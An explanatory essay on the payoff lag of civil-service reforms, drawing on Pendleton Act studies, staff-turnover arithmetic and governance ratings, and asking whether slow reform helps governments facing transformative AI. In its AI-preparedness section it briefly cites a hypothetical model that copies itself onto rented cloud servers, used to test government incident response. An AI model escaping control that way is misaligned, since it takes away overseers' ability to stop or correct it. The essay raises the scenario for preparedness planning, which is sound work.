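# How long civil-service reform takes to pay off, and whether that is too slow if transformative AI comes soon

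## What is the payoff lag of a civil-service reform, and why does AI make it matter?

A civil service is the permanent staff of a government, including the tax officers, benefits clerks, inspectors, analysts and managers who stay in their posts when ministers change. Civil-service reform is a deliberate change in how a government recruits, protects, pays, manages or organises these people. Governments pursue it to save money or curb corruption, among other reasons, but they usually promise better performance, meaning fewer errors, faster decisions, lower costs and better outcomes for the public. Better performance adds to state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. *The Mechanisms of Persistent Implementation Failure*, a study of countries whose administrations improve very slowly if at all, treats state capacity as a part of development in its own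 right, alongside economic growth.

Civil-service reforms that improve government can take anywhere from months to decades to do so. This has always been awkward for politicians who face an election in four years. If artificial intelligence (AI) changes economies and security within a similar period, a slow reform might also pay off too late to help a government handle those changes.

### Five families of reform

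There is no agreed way to classify civil-service reforms. GSDRC's *Concepts reform objectives and approaches*, a guide from a research service on governance and development, lists six approaches, following the scholar Willy McCourt. They range from building rule-bound hierarchies in newly independent states to letting citizens set the priorities, and the guide notes that they overlap. Five broader groups are enough to discuss how long reforms take to pay off.

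Reforms of hiring and job protection usually replace patronage, in which public jobs are given in return for political support, with a merit system, in which people are hired by examination or qualification and are usually protected from dismissal for political reasons. A customs clerk who would have got his job by campaigning for the winning party, and lost it when the party lost, instead gets it by passing a test and keeps it when the minister changes. Some reforms instead loosen protection or change who decides disputes. In July 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, finalised rules that move several types of appeal against dismissal and similar sanctions from a separate board to OPM itself (Wagner, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, 2026).

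Pay and appraisal reforms change what a civil servant gains by doing well. A supervisor rates a clerk's work each year, and the rating helps to decide a bonus or a promotion. Promotion rules can also set a minimum wait. For example, US federal employees generally had to serve 52 weeks in the grade below before promotion to grade six or higher on the main pay scale, until OPM abolished the requirement in October 2026, according to the official text that RedState's *Federal Personnel Office Shocks the System* (2026) reprints.

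Reorganisation changes how government bodies are structured and who controls them. For example, a ministry might hand its hospitals to boards with their own budgets, or split a large department into agencies whose heads can do their own hiring. Management practice is how supervisors run daily work, and changing it may need no new law. The manager of a benefits office might start reviewing the oldest unresolved claims with her team every Monday, and let caseworkers settle small claims without a second signature. Targets and delivery methods set a result and press officials to achieve it. A passport office might promise passports within ten working days and publish how often it succeeds, while a small unit close to the head of government calls the office when its success rate falls.

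Real reforms mix these. GSDRC also observes that they often lack an explicit theory of change, an account of the steps by which the new arrangement will lead to the better result. Without one, it is hard to say how long the result should take.

### From the rule to the staff to the results

A change to civil-service rules can take legal effect in a single day, though drafting it no doubt takes longer. At the start of December 2026, Hong Kong's government announced that a stricter disciplinary regime for civil servants would take effect that Friday (The Standard, *Civil service disciplinary overhaul to take effect Friday with expanded pay withholding*, 2026). The changes remove duplicate hearings and let the authorities withhold suspended officers' pay in more circumstances.

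Changing the staff takes longer than changing the rule, because it depends on decisions other people make after the rule changes. OPM could remove the American waiting period for promotion with one regulation, but the pool of people ready to move up will change only as supervisors hand out work differently. Tarquinii (2026), in *OPM is ending a promotion rule, but agencies still have work to do*, argues from experience as a federal personnel chief that managers need to pay closer attention to who gets the assignments that make someone a credible candidate for promotion.

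A changed staff may still deliver the same results. The clearest case is the Pendleton Act of 1883, which brought in entry exams for some US federal jobs. In the Customs Service the exams applied to collection districts with 50 or more employees, so Moreira and Pérez (2021), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, could compare those districts with smaller ones before and after the law. New recruits to the exam posts had better professional backgrounds. Turnover over two years was 27% lower in the reformed districts, and after ten years exam recruits made up nearly 60% of their employees. Yet Moreira and Pérez found no gain in revenue collected per dollar spent, even over twenty years. In the journal version, Moreira and Pérez (2024) put much of this down to the law's incomplete reach, because districts hired more people into the posts that needed no exam and politicians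 still chose the district heads. Revenue per dollar would not capture faster clearance of goods or a more faithful application of the tariff, but it was the measure that reformers of the time used when they complained about patronage.

Pritchett and de Weijer (2010), in *Fragile States*, argue that passing a civil-service law is much easier than getting the service to work, and that an organisation can survive by looking competent if nobody judges it by results. They call this isomorphic mimicry, a term from biology, where some harmless flies look and sound like bees. On a rating of bureaucratic quality that runs from 0 to 4, the average fragile state scored 1. To reach 2.5, it would need about 20 years at the average pace of the twenty fastest-improving countries, or 12 years at the pace of Guyana, which improved fastest among countries that started below 2.5. Pritchett and de Weijer concede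 that such ratings may partly reward appearances. The figures also describe very weak states, and they don't show how long a single reform would take in Canada or Korea.

### What the payoff lag counts

The payoff lag is the time from the decision to reform until a measurable change in what the organisation delivers. Adopting the rule or recruiting better people does not in itself count as a payoff. By this definition, the Pendleton Act's lag in the customs districts was longer than twenty years when measured by revenue collected per dollar spent, if the payoff ever came.

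The payoff lag also leaves out the politics before a decision, which can take as long as everything that follows. A congressman introduced the first US civil-service reform bill in 1865, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*, and the Pendleton Act came eighteen years later. If no government has yet chosen a reform, the total wait includes both the time to reach a decision and the payoff lag.

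The payoff also has to be measurable, which is difficult in much of government. Public organisations tend to have broad goals, and an observer can seldom trace a result to particular officials. Researchers have therefore mostly studied clearly defined tasks, often those of specialised junior staff, as VoxEU's *Bureaucracy and development* points out. GSDRC's *What do we know about civil service reform?* reports that the evidence on performance-related pay in core departments is uncertain because their output is difficult to quantify. Paying staff for what can be counted can also backfire where the desired outcome is broad, since they may neglect the rest, as the International Growth Centre's *Rewarding bureaucrats* cautions. So the best-measured lags will tend to come from offices that collect taxes or issue documents. Judging whether an AI system is safe to release looks more like the work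 of a core department, so we can be less confident that those estimates apply to it.

A single figure for the lag can also obscure the difference between a reform's first visible effect and its full effect. The first visible effect is the earliest change in results that an observer can distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. The full effect is the level that results reach once the reform has worked its way through the organisation. Suppose an exam applies only to new recruits, 8% of staff leave each year (newcomers as often as old hands), and the office replaces everyone who leaves. After *t* years, exam recruits make up 1 − 0.92^*t* of the staff, which is 8% after one year, 22% after three and 57% after ten. The share does not reach 90% until about year 28. If exam recruits do better work and results improve in proportion to their share of the staff, an evaluator might detect an effect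 in year three with most of the benefit still to come. A reform of management practice need not wait for staff to leave, so its first visible effect and full effect could be much closer together.

Performance can also get worse at first, as staff learn new systems, managers spend time on the reorganisation, and experienced people leave. This loss of performance during a reform is its transition cost, and it comes before most of the benefit.

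### What advances in AI may ask of governments

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky named three developments that would probably qualify:

- AI that can do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology which then drives such a transition;
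- AI that can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its core that itself becomes the main driver of the change.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which refers to a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that only speeds up science might transform the world even if it lacked many human abilities. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that, even with his examples, it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would amount to. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will do by 2030 and still disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived.

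An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives, and a short timeline puts that date within about three years. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036 gives one point on such a distribution, though forecasters have since seen a decade of progress. Takeoff is the period from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and it may last months or many years. How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins. If AI research is automated in 2029, an eight-year takeoff would leave officials a good deal of time to work, while an eight-month takeoff would leave them almost none.

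This work starts with judging evidence, because developers test their own systems and officials have to know whether to believe the results. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes a similar problem under Basel II, the international rules on bank capital. Banks disclosed their internal risk models as required, but regulators lacked the technical skill to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the 2008 crisis. Enforcing rules on AI raises the same difficulty. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) notes that developers publish different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a system has crossed one.

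Governments will also have to respond to incidents. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers officials would have to stop it. In their pilot, they judged that without preparation, governments could not field most of the necessary capabilities in time. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and consider the results tentative. Finally, governments will face shocks to jobs and security. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that crime and other misuse already do real harm, while effects on employment build up gradually.

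The same study used public information up to August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public information mostly shows whether an arrangement exists, not how well its staff would cope in practice. There is some reason to doubt that they would cope well. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Learning as infrastructure* argues that most bureaucracies developed to provide accountability and predictability in fairly stable conditions, and Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that a government that falls behind in its own use of AI may be unable to respond effectively.

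### The dilemma

Suppose a government decides at the end of 2026 on a reform with a payoff lag of ten years. The reform matures in 2036, too late to help with a crisis in 2029. If the transition strains the government in those first years, it may even leave it slightly less able to deal with that crisis. But if the hard decisions come in 2036, the reform will be ready for them only if the government starts by the end of 2026.

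Which of these matters more depends partly on how likely each date is, and Mengesha and colleagues report that expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude. It also depends on leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline proves correct. A few months' work on an emergency plan might have high leverage if the crisis comes in 2029 and very little if it comes in 2036, when the plan is out of date and its writers have moved on. Slow reform might then serve as a hedge, an investment that pays off in scenarios where the main investment does not. It may not be a good hedge, though, because both draw on the same budget and often on the same capable managers.

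Existing planning routines give little help in deciding whether to start a reform that takes ten years to deliver benefits. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so such a reform could not be justified by its effect on the risks listed there. Waiting for forecasts to settle also delays the benefits, and a government that holds off until 2029 to see how far AI has come won't get them until 2039.

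## How quickly did merit hiring and job protection improve US government work?

The Pendleton Act of 1883 brought better-qualified clerks into the Customs Service but did not increase revenue per dollar spent. The Customs Service employed about 3% of federal staff, while the Post Office employed about a third. The Act covered the largest post offices, also from 1883. Delivery errors fell by nearly a fifth on average over the years after an office came under the Act, and the recruits who had passed an exam seem to have contributed little to the improvement.

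### How the Act spread

Under patronage, federal employees had to campaign for the party that appointed them and pay it part of their salaries. In July 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield, who died that September. President Arthur signed the Pendleton Act in January 1883. Starting that summer, anyone filling a "classified" post had to choose among the four highest scorers in an open exam. The Act also banned party levies on the salaries of all federal workers.

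At first, the Pendleton Act applied merit hiring to only about 10% of federal jobs, which were in Washington, large customs houses and post offices with at least 50 employees. The Civil Service Commission, which oversaw the exams, wanted to give the new system a fair test while limiting the damage if it failed, and it suspected that patronage did the most harm in big offices. Presidents then added more jobs by executive order. By 1921 the merit system covered 80% of the federal civilian workforce, according to a 2023 draft of *Strengthening State Capacity* by the economists Aneja and Xu.

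The Act's rules spread faster in the Post Office than in the government as a whole. They covered post offices in 23 large cities in 1883, and about 30 more over the next nine years as those offices grew past 50 employees. In 1893 President Benjamin Harrison extended the rules to every office with free home delivery, which added 556 cities. Most of these cities therefore could not benefit from the Act in its first ten years, however quickly it worked once it reached them, so the payoff lag looks much longer for the government as a whole than for a single office.

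### Comparing changes instead of levels

Delivery errors might have fallen after 1883 for reasons unrelated to hiring, such as better railway connections. The reformed offices were also much bigger than the rest, so comparing error counts between the two groups would mostly measure size. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing the change in errors at the reformed offices with the change at the others.

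Suppose errors in a reformed city fall from 1,000 a year to 900, while errors in unreformed cities rise 10%, from 200 to 220. If the reformed city had followed the same trend, it would have made 1,100 errors. It made 18% fewer than that, and economists using this method attribute the difference to the reform. They usually calculate it with logarithms, so the estimated coefficient is ln(900/1,000) − ln(220/200) ≈ −0.20, which means a fall of about 18%.

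The calculation depends on the assumption that both groups would have moved in parallel without the reform. Nobody can observe that directly, but Aneja and Xu checked the years before an office was reformed and found no significant difference in trend between the groups.

The comparison needed checking because the average unreformed post office had between four and five employees, while those reformed in 1883 had around 200. Aneja and Xu therefore compared cities within the same state and, in most versions of the estimate, let offices' errors follow different paths over time depending on their initial size. They pooled the reform waves, aligning them by years since reform, from four years before to eight years after. Oakland, which came under the Act in 1888, could serve as a comparison city for some of the earlier reforms.

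The measure of errors is unusually trustworthy for the nineteenth century because post offices weren't reporting their own mistakes. Clerks of the Railway Mail Service, a separate branch that sorted mail in transit, recorded each time a post office had routed mail towards the wrong city. The measure excludes letters delivered to the wrong address in the right city. The records cover 2,319 cities between 1879 and 1901.

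### Post offices improved within eight years

In the 2023 draft, delivery errors fell by 15–20%, averaged over the year of reform and the eight years after it. The published article, *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024), confirms the finding, with an estimate at the upper end of that range. The *Online Appendix for "Strengthening State Capacity"* reports a coefficient of −0.20, which corresponds to the 18% fall in the example above. The American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) rounds this to 20%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 30%, so we can be fairly sure that errors fell but much less sure by how much.

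The published figure differs from the draft's partly because it leaves out the 29 cities that grew past the 50-employee threshold between the two big waves, since whatever made them grow might also have changed their error rate. With those cities included, the estimate drops to about 14%. Excluding them seems reasonable only if the two remaining waves agree, and they roughly do. In the draft, the 1883 cities alone show a fall about as large as the 1893 cities do. But only 23 cities are in the 1883 wave, and their estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the result depends mostly on the 1893 wave.

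Aneja and Xu describe a clear drop in errors after the reform, with a gap that widened gradually and then levelled out. The first visible effect therefore came well within the eight-year window, and the levelling-out suggests that offices had most of the benefit before the window closed. The benefit may have shrunk later. Lai (2025), in *Lecture 13*, a set of teaching slides on bureaucracy, points out that these are short-run results and asks whether the effect on incentives might fade.

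Aneja and Xu also estimate that, in the cities reformed in 1883, each carrier handled about 15% more mail and the cost per item fell by about 12%. Cost records for these cities run until 1891. Both estimates are only marginally statistically significant, but they make it harder to argue that offices cut errors simply by working more slowly.

Aneja and Xu also tested several rival explanations. Reformed offices did not take on significantly more staff or receive significantly less mail. The Post Office did not send them more inspectors, and telegraph and railway employment did not grow significantly faster around them. The result also holds when they remove any one of the 1883 cities, or any one state from the 1893 wave, so New York alone cannot explain it.

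### The gain did not wait for new recruits

Five years after the reform, half the staff of the average reformed post office were still patronage appointees. If better recruits had been the main source of improvement, errors should have fallen slowly and kept falling as more of them joined.

It isn't clear that the reform brought in better recruits. New postal workers were about as likely as before to be literate, to be foreign-born and to come from the state where they worked, and they were of similar age. These are crude measures of quality, since literacy doesn't show how careful a worker is, and the census of the time did not record schooling. Aneja and Xu could also match only about a third of new workers to census records. Still, a large change in who was hired would probably have shown up in at least one of these measures.

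Postal workers did stay longer after the reform. In the draft, about 18% left in a given year, and the reform cut this by four to five percentage points, almost entirely in presidential election years. The published estimate is larger, at 13 points, with a wide margin of error. Staff whom politicians had appointed before the reform also became less likely to leave, so the change can't be explained by exam recruits being more inclined to stay in a job.

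Errors also fell mainly in election years. In the draft, the reform lowered a measure of the error rate, which averaged 0.35, by 0.03 in ordinary years, too little to distinguish from zero, and by a further 0.13 in election years. Xu told the American Economic Association that he and Aneja had at first expected merit selection to explain the gains, but they found that the gains appeared when elections would otherwise have led to clerks and carriers "getting fired and replaced".

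This mechanism can work from the first election after a reform, because it only requires staff who already know the sorting scheme to keep their jobs. But Aneja and Xu found similar, gradual improvement in both waves of cities. On its own, the mechanism should have improved the 1883 cities sharply in 1884 and the 1893 cities sharply in 1896, three years after their reform. The slower pace may reflect growing experience, since clerks who keep their jobs through one election have longer to learn before the next. Average time in post rose by about 0.8 years in the published estimate, from a low base of 1.4 years in the draft data.

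Keeping staff also slows their replacement. If 18% of staff left each year, newcomers would make up about 63% of an office after five years. At 13%, they would make up about 50%, which is close to what Aneja and Xu observed. So the quick benefit of keeping staff partly delayed the slower benefit of hiring by exam, assuming that exam recruits were better.

### Why an exam made firing less attractive

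The law did surprisingly much for job security, given that it was about hiring, and the two research teams describe it differently. Aneja and Xu treat protection from arbitrary dismissal as one of its provisions. Moreira and Pérez stress that it gave nobody tenure. It forbade firing people for refusing to campaign for a party or give it money, but a new administration could otherwise dismiss anyone it liked. Federal law did not require just cause for dismissal until later reforms, particularly a 1912 act.

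The difference between merit hiring and job protection matters less for the results than it might seem, because hiring by exam also discourages political firing. A postmaster gains nothing by dismissing a clerk to make room for a party worker if the vacancy must go to a high scorer in an exam. The Civil Service Commission predicted this effect at the time, and turnover in the Customs Service fits the prediction. Turnover fell mainly in the staff lists of 1887 and 1891, the first lists after each change of party in the presidency. Moreira and Pérez found almost no effect in other years.

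Hiring rules can change how politicians treat existing staff almost at once, even if the rules take decades to change the staff themselves. That early effect is useful to a government that needs quick results. We can't tell from either study how much a formal guarantee of tenure would have added.

### Better customs clerks, but not enough of them

The Customs Service had the same fall in politically timed turnover and a clearer improvement in recruits. Before the reform, fewer than one in ten new employees came from a professional occupation such as law or accountancy. For posts that required an exam, the reform raised this share by nine percentage points and cut the share who had previously held an unskilled job or no job by eleven. The exams tested bookkeeping, arithmetic or measuring, depending on the post, so the change probably reflects some real improvement in skill.

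There were reasons to expect this to raise revenue. Importers paid duty partly on the value of their goods, and a clerk who couldn't read a foreign invoice couldn't challenge the value it stated. Before the reform, districts whose share of former professionals rose had tended to collect more. In 1897 the Civil Service Commission announced that the merit system had cut the cost of collecting customs revenue by about a quarter. Moreira and Pérez could find no clear basis for the figure. Total spending on collection was 8% higher in 1897 than in 1883, even though prices had generally fallen.

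Their own comparison, which covers 11 reformed districts, shows no significant change in spending or revenue. Leaving out the first five years after the reform makes little difference, so the benefit did not simply appear later, in years six to ten.

Moreira and Pérez partly blame this on exemptions based on pay. The exam rule applied only to posts paying $900 a year or more, and local managers soon learned to hire below that threshold. Before the reform, fewer than 15% of employees in the affected districts held posts of the kind it exempted. The reform raised that share by 18 percentage points, and by 26 points among new hires. The number of people in exempt posts grew by 62%, while the number in exam posts fell by about a fifth, though the size of the fall is less certain. The customs house in Burlington, Vermont, had 21 posts subject to examination when a new head took over under President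 Cleveland, and only three by March 1888.

Congress set most of the service's budget, and the reform did not change the total. A manager who could no longer give a supporter a $1,200 clerkship could instead spend the money on more than one lower-paid position that required no exam. People in these positions were less likely to have worked in a profession before and more likely to have done unskilled work. In reformed districts, the share of all staff with a professional background barely rose.

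The president also continued to nominate the collector of customs, who headed each district and could hire and dismiss staff. To see whether collectors mattered, Moreira and Pérez looked at 33 who died in office, since a death is unlikely to be a response to bad results. District spending varied 76% more around these deaths than it normally would. The evidence is weaker for revenue and for revenue per dollar spent. Who ran a district probably made a difference, but this doesn't show that a collector chosen on merit would have run it better.

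The finding that nothing improved over twenty years is also limited, because Moreira and Pérez could cleanly compare reformed districts with unreformed ones for only about ten of those years. The government began extending the exam rules to smaller districts in 1894, and by 1896 only 63 customs employees nationwide remained outside them. From then on, the comparison was between districts reformed early and districts reformed late. The later years show that the early districts did not improve more than the late ones, which is weaker than showing that the reform never improved performance.

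### The two results are compatible

The cost per item fell by about 12% in the post offices, while customs apparently did not improve, but the customs estimates are too imprecise to show that the same law had different effects. Moreira and Pérez can rule out only a fall in customs spending of more than 17% and a rise in revenue of more than 21%, so customs could have had an efficiency gain as large as the post offices did. Aneja and Xu also note that their own estimate falls inside the confidence intervals for customs. With 11 reformed customs districts, Moreira and Pérez could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

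There are also good reasons to think the effect was smaller in customs. The exam rules in a reformed post office covered every clerk and carrier, so a postmaster had no low-paid exempt jobs to fill with supporters. Sorting mail is repetitive work at which people improve with practice, and a misrouted letter leaves evidence of the mistake. Customs revenue depends on trade and tariffs as well as the staff. We can't tell from the data how much of the difference comes from the design of the reform and how much from the way performance was measured.

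A reformer choosing between the two designs would still do better to copy the one used in the post offices, because managers cannot easily bypass the exam when the rule covers every clerk and carrier.

### Police departments and city governments

Cities and states adopted their own merit systems. Most American cities still ran on patronage at the turn of the twentieth century (Anzia and Trounstine 2024, *Civil Service Adoption in America*). Rauch (1995), in *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth*, found that cities with reformed civil services invested more in roads, sewers and water supply.

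This is evidence that a merit system can change a government's priorities, perhaps because officials who expect to stay can wait for a project to finish. It is less useful for measuring speed. Residents benefit from sewer spending only once the pipes are in the ground, so the benefits must have taken longer to arrive than the change in budgets.

In *Civil Service Reforms* (2019), Ornaghi studied police departments in the mid-twentieth century. According to Moreira and Pérez, cities whose police worked under a merit system had less crime than those whose police worked under patronage, but Ornaghi found no effect on officers' qualifications or turnover. That would be evidence against the view that lower turnover is the only quick route to better performance. Officers might have worked differently because their careers no longer depended on a politician's favour.

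Moreira and Pérez suggest limits in Ornaghi's data as another possible explanation. She had no police personnel records and had to identify officers from the census, by occupation and city of residence. An officer who lived in one city and worked in another would be assigned to the wrong department, and an improvement confined to new recruits would be hard to detect across the whole force. She also lacked data on local elections, so she could not check for the politically timed departures that account for the results in the federal agencies. If they are right, her study supports the direction of the effect but does not show when the improvement began.

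As in the customs houses, state and local reforms that left politicians free to pick the top officials were associated with smaller improvements. Moreira and Pérez cite work by Ornaghi and by the economist Gergely Ujhelyi showing this pattern.

### Where the fast effect could happen again

Stopping election-year dismissals improved government work quickly. Better recruitment was slower to help. In customs, the quality of recruits clearly rose, but results had not measurably improved after ten years. A new merit law could not repeat the quick gain of the 1880s, because American post offices no longer dismiss large numbers of staff after elections. The Center for Effective Government, a research centre at the University of Chicago, counts about 4,000 federal posts open to political selection today, roughly 0.2% of the workforce. Removing protection might bring back some of the old losses, but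 Aneja and Xu, who studied postal clerks and carriers, caution that the effects of protecting officials from politics probably depend on how senior they are and how much their work changes with the party in power.

The nineteenth-century record may apply better to poorer countries where politicians still hand out public jobs, a parallel that Moreira and Pérez draw themselves. A reform there that kept tax officers or nurses in their posts through the next change of government could plausibly show results within one electoral cycle. But governments would have to follow the reform in practice. By 2015, 94 of the 117 countries with available data had laws requiring merit-based hiring in the public sector. Schuster (2017) found little association between having such a law and how survey respondents said governments actually hired.

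## Why do broad reforms take a decade or more?

The Pendleton Act improved American post offices within eight years of reaching them, but merit hiring took almost four decades to cover most federal jobs. Reform of a whole civil service tends to move closer to that slower pace. After the law passes, the government has to extend it to more posts, wait for staff to leave, replace them, and get everyone working in the new way before results improve noticeably. These stages overlap, so the payoff comes sooner than if each waited for the last to finish, but a delay at one stage usually holds back the later ones.

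### The law is the quick part

The World Bank contrasts civil-service reform with a change in interest rates, which a few central bankers can make. A new rule on merit promotion depends on thousands of officials, many of whom can keep handing out favours while claiming to support the rule.

*What Does Reform Look Like?*, a chapter of Williams's *Reform as Process* (2026), describes a reform in Zambia that was only partly carried out. At the end of 2001 the government moved its permanent secretaries, the officials who run ministries, from permanent posts to three-year contracts. Renewal was supposed to depend on meeting performance targets, but nobody set meaningful ones, and the permanent secretaries lacked even basic job descriptions. Both sides had reasons to accept this, since the officials got three lucrative years before retirement and politicians gained more power over them.

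### Waiting for people to leave

A reform of hiring spreads only as fast as existing staff leave. If a share *q* of the staff leaves each year and the government replaces all of them, then after *t* years:

share replaced = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*

If 6% of staff leave and are replaced each year, 27% are new after five years, 46% after ten, and half after about eleven.

| Yearly exit rate | New staff after 5 years | New staff after 10 years | Years until half are new |
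|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 34% | 17 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 14 |
| 6% | 27% | 46% | 11 |
| 8% | 34% | 57% | 8 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 7 |

For the US and UK civil services, a reasonable working assumption is that new recruits replace 5–10% of staff in an ordinary year, though this is not an official count. At that rate, replacing half the staff would take about seven to fourteen years. Official turnover figures can overstate replacement if they include moves between ministries, which don't make room for new recruits to the service, or departures that leave posts unfilled. For example, a government that cuts its workforce and freezes hiring can have a very high exit rate and almost no new staff.

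The formula is exact only if *q* is the exit rate among staff hired before the reform began. New recruits often leave sooner than long-serving colleagues. If 6% of all staff leave each year but only 4% of those hired before the reform do, the 4% row applies, and half the staff will still predate the reform after seventeen years.

Phasing in a reform lengthens the wait. Suppose a government applies a new exam to a fifth of its posts immediately and to another fifth in each of the next four years. At a 6% exit rate, exam recruits make up 17% of staff after five years, compared with 27% if the exam had covered every post from the start. They make up half of staff after about thirteen years. The senior managers who set priorities change later still. If recruits enter at the bottom and need fifteen years to reach senior management, every senior manager could still predate the reform when 60% of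 the staff are new.

A government can speed this up by hiring outsiders directly into important posts. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises countries emerging from conflict or authoritarian rule, recommends doing this first and building a merit system for everyone else afterwards, in *Civil Service Reform in Times of Transition* (2020). A government can also push existing staff out, as Zambia tried to do in the 1990s with a plan to lay off a quarter of its civil servants and demand more education from the rest. Unions resisted, lawsuits and severance payments used up most of the savings, and fewer people left than planned. Many of those who did leave were patronage appointees who knew how to do the work, and one civil servant told Williams that the service ended up with people who were "qualified, but surprisingly not competent".

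### Learning the routines and seeing the results

New procedures also take time to affect daily work, even when the staff stay the same. Zambia introduced a modern annual appraisal system in the later part of its 1993–1999 reform programme, and its next programme tried to tie rewards and penalties to the results. External reviews in 2005 and 2008 found no such rewards or penalties. Many employees were not appraised every year, and the rest treated the form as paperwork needed for a pay rise. The reviewers thought the system was well designed and blamed the way officials used it.

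*Public Sector Reform* (2008), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes a similar problem with new technology in Ghana, where a computerised system for managing public money stalled until reformers turned to the habits and incentives of its intended users. Individual learning is slow too. IFIT suggests that outside experts work alongside an official for one to three years, gradually handing over the job until the official can do it alone.

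Even a real improvement may take years to show up in the figures. Suppose an office's yearly error count has no underlying trend and a standard deviation of about 8%. If we compare equal periods before and after a reform, we could distinguish a lasting 15% fall from chance after about three years, but a lasting 5% fall only after about twenty. Researchers can shorten the wait by pooling hundreds of offices, as the post office study did, but when a reform applies to the whole government at once, there are no unreformed offices for comparison.

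According to IFIT's rules of thumb, small changes can happen within six months, a visible impact usually takes at least three to five years, and a reform needs well over a decade to take root. IFIT draws on experience in countries such as Albania, Nigeria and Afghanistan but gives no data behind the figures, so they are best read as informed judgement. Staff turnover does fit these figures. If 6% of staff leave and are replaced each year, between 17% and 27% are new after three to five years, which might be enough for a first visible effect, though the full effect is still far off.

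### How fast whole governments have improved

Another way to estimate the delay is to ignore individual reforms and see how quickly governments as a whole have become more capable. Pritchett and de Weijer did this with the 0-to-4 rating of bureaucratic quality, from a commercial guide to country risk. They chose 2.5 as good enough for a fragile state, about the level of Kenya or Malawi at the time, and divided the distance by the speed:

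years needed = (2.5 − 1) ÷ yearly change in the rating

Guyana's rating rose from 0 to 3 between 1985 and 2009, or 0.125 points a year, which gives the 12-year estimate. The 20-year estimate uses the average gain of the twenty fastest countries, about 0.075 points a year. The average developing country outside the fragile group gained only about 0.013 points a year, and at that pace the same improvement would take 116 years. Fragile states' own ratings had been falling, so they would never achieve it if that trend continued.

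Pritchett and de Weijer also estimated a longer-run pace by assuming that a typical fragile state became independent fifty years ago with no administrative capability. Such a state now scores 1, so at the same pace the next 1.5 points would take another 75 years. Assuming a start from zero is generous, because a country that began higher has made less progress.

They repeated the exercise with other ratings, each with its own modest threshold:

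| Rating | Years at the average pace outside the fragile group | Years at the pace of the fastest twenty | Years at the pace of the fastest country to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality | 116 | 20 | 12 |
| Control of corruption (country-risk guide) | Never | 27 | 14 |
| Government effectiveness (World Bank) | 2,646 | 36 | 13 |
| Rule of law (World Bank) | Never | 41 | 17 |

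The figures for the fastest countries deserve more attention than the averages. At the time, the World Bank rescaled its governance indicators each year so that the average country scored about zero. The scale could not show all countries improving together, so we can learn almost nothing from the 2,646-year figure. The 116-year figure comes from a rating without that problem, but it includes governments that made no serious attempt at reform, so it measures how slowly administrations generally improve rather than how long a determined reform takes.

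Even the fastest countries are an uncertain guide. Pritchett and de Weijer chose them in hindsight, so some of their progress may be luck or generous scoring, and a government that plans to match them is assuming it will be exceptional. Some rapid gains are also recoveries from collapse. Iraq's score on the World Bank's rating of regulatory quality rose faster than any other country's, from −2.94 in 1996 to −1.09 in 2008, but it was still far below the threshold.

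Progress may also not follow a straight line. A rating with so few steps can stay flat for years and then jump, so Guyana's 0.125 points a year is only an average. Pritchett and de Weijer acknowledge that fragile states' recent declines don't predict their future very well, since countries often enter the category because they have just had a bad decade. All of these ratings also depend on the judgement of outsiders, who may be late to notice real changes or may rate a government highly for looking modern.

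The number of years does not apply to rich countries. Singapore and Israel already score 4, so the scale cannot record an improvement there, and a rich government seldom has to rebuild its administration while recovering from a war. But the planning test is still useful. A minister who promises a change faster than any comparable government has managed should be able to explain why her government will be the exception. Pritchett and de Weijer call planning without such a reason wishful thinking. They also warn that giving a weak organisation too many tasks too early can destroy the little capability it has.

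### How often reforms succeed

Many civil-service reforms never pay off, so they have no payoff lag to measure. The World Bank has the longest record of funding such reforms in poorer countries, and its success rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

A 2008 evaluation by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group looked at reforms the Bank had supported between 1999 and 2006, using Bank staff's ratings of each country. Financial management improved in about two-thirds of the countries that borrowed for it, but civil-service performance improved in fewer than half of those that borrowed for civil-service reform. People also cite a 42% success rate among 71 World Bank-funded reforms, though the origin of that figure is unclear. The 2008 evaluation is a plausible source, but its headline finding counts countries whose ratings rose, not reforms that worked.

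A country can improve for reasons other than a World Bank loan. The Bretton Woods Project, a group that scrutinises the Bank, calls it "tenuous" to infer the effect of particular loans from broad, subjective scores in *Evaluation faults Bank's same old formula for public sector reforms* (2008). Such scores could overstate a loan's effect where the country would have improved anyway, or understate it where a reform prevented a decline.

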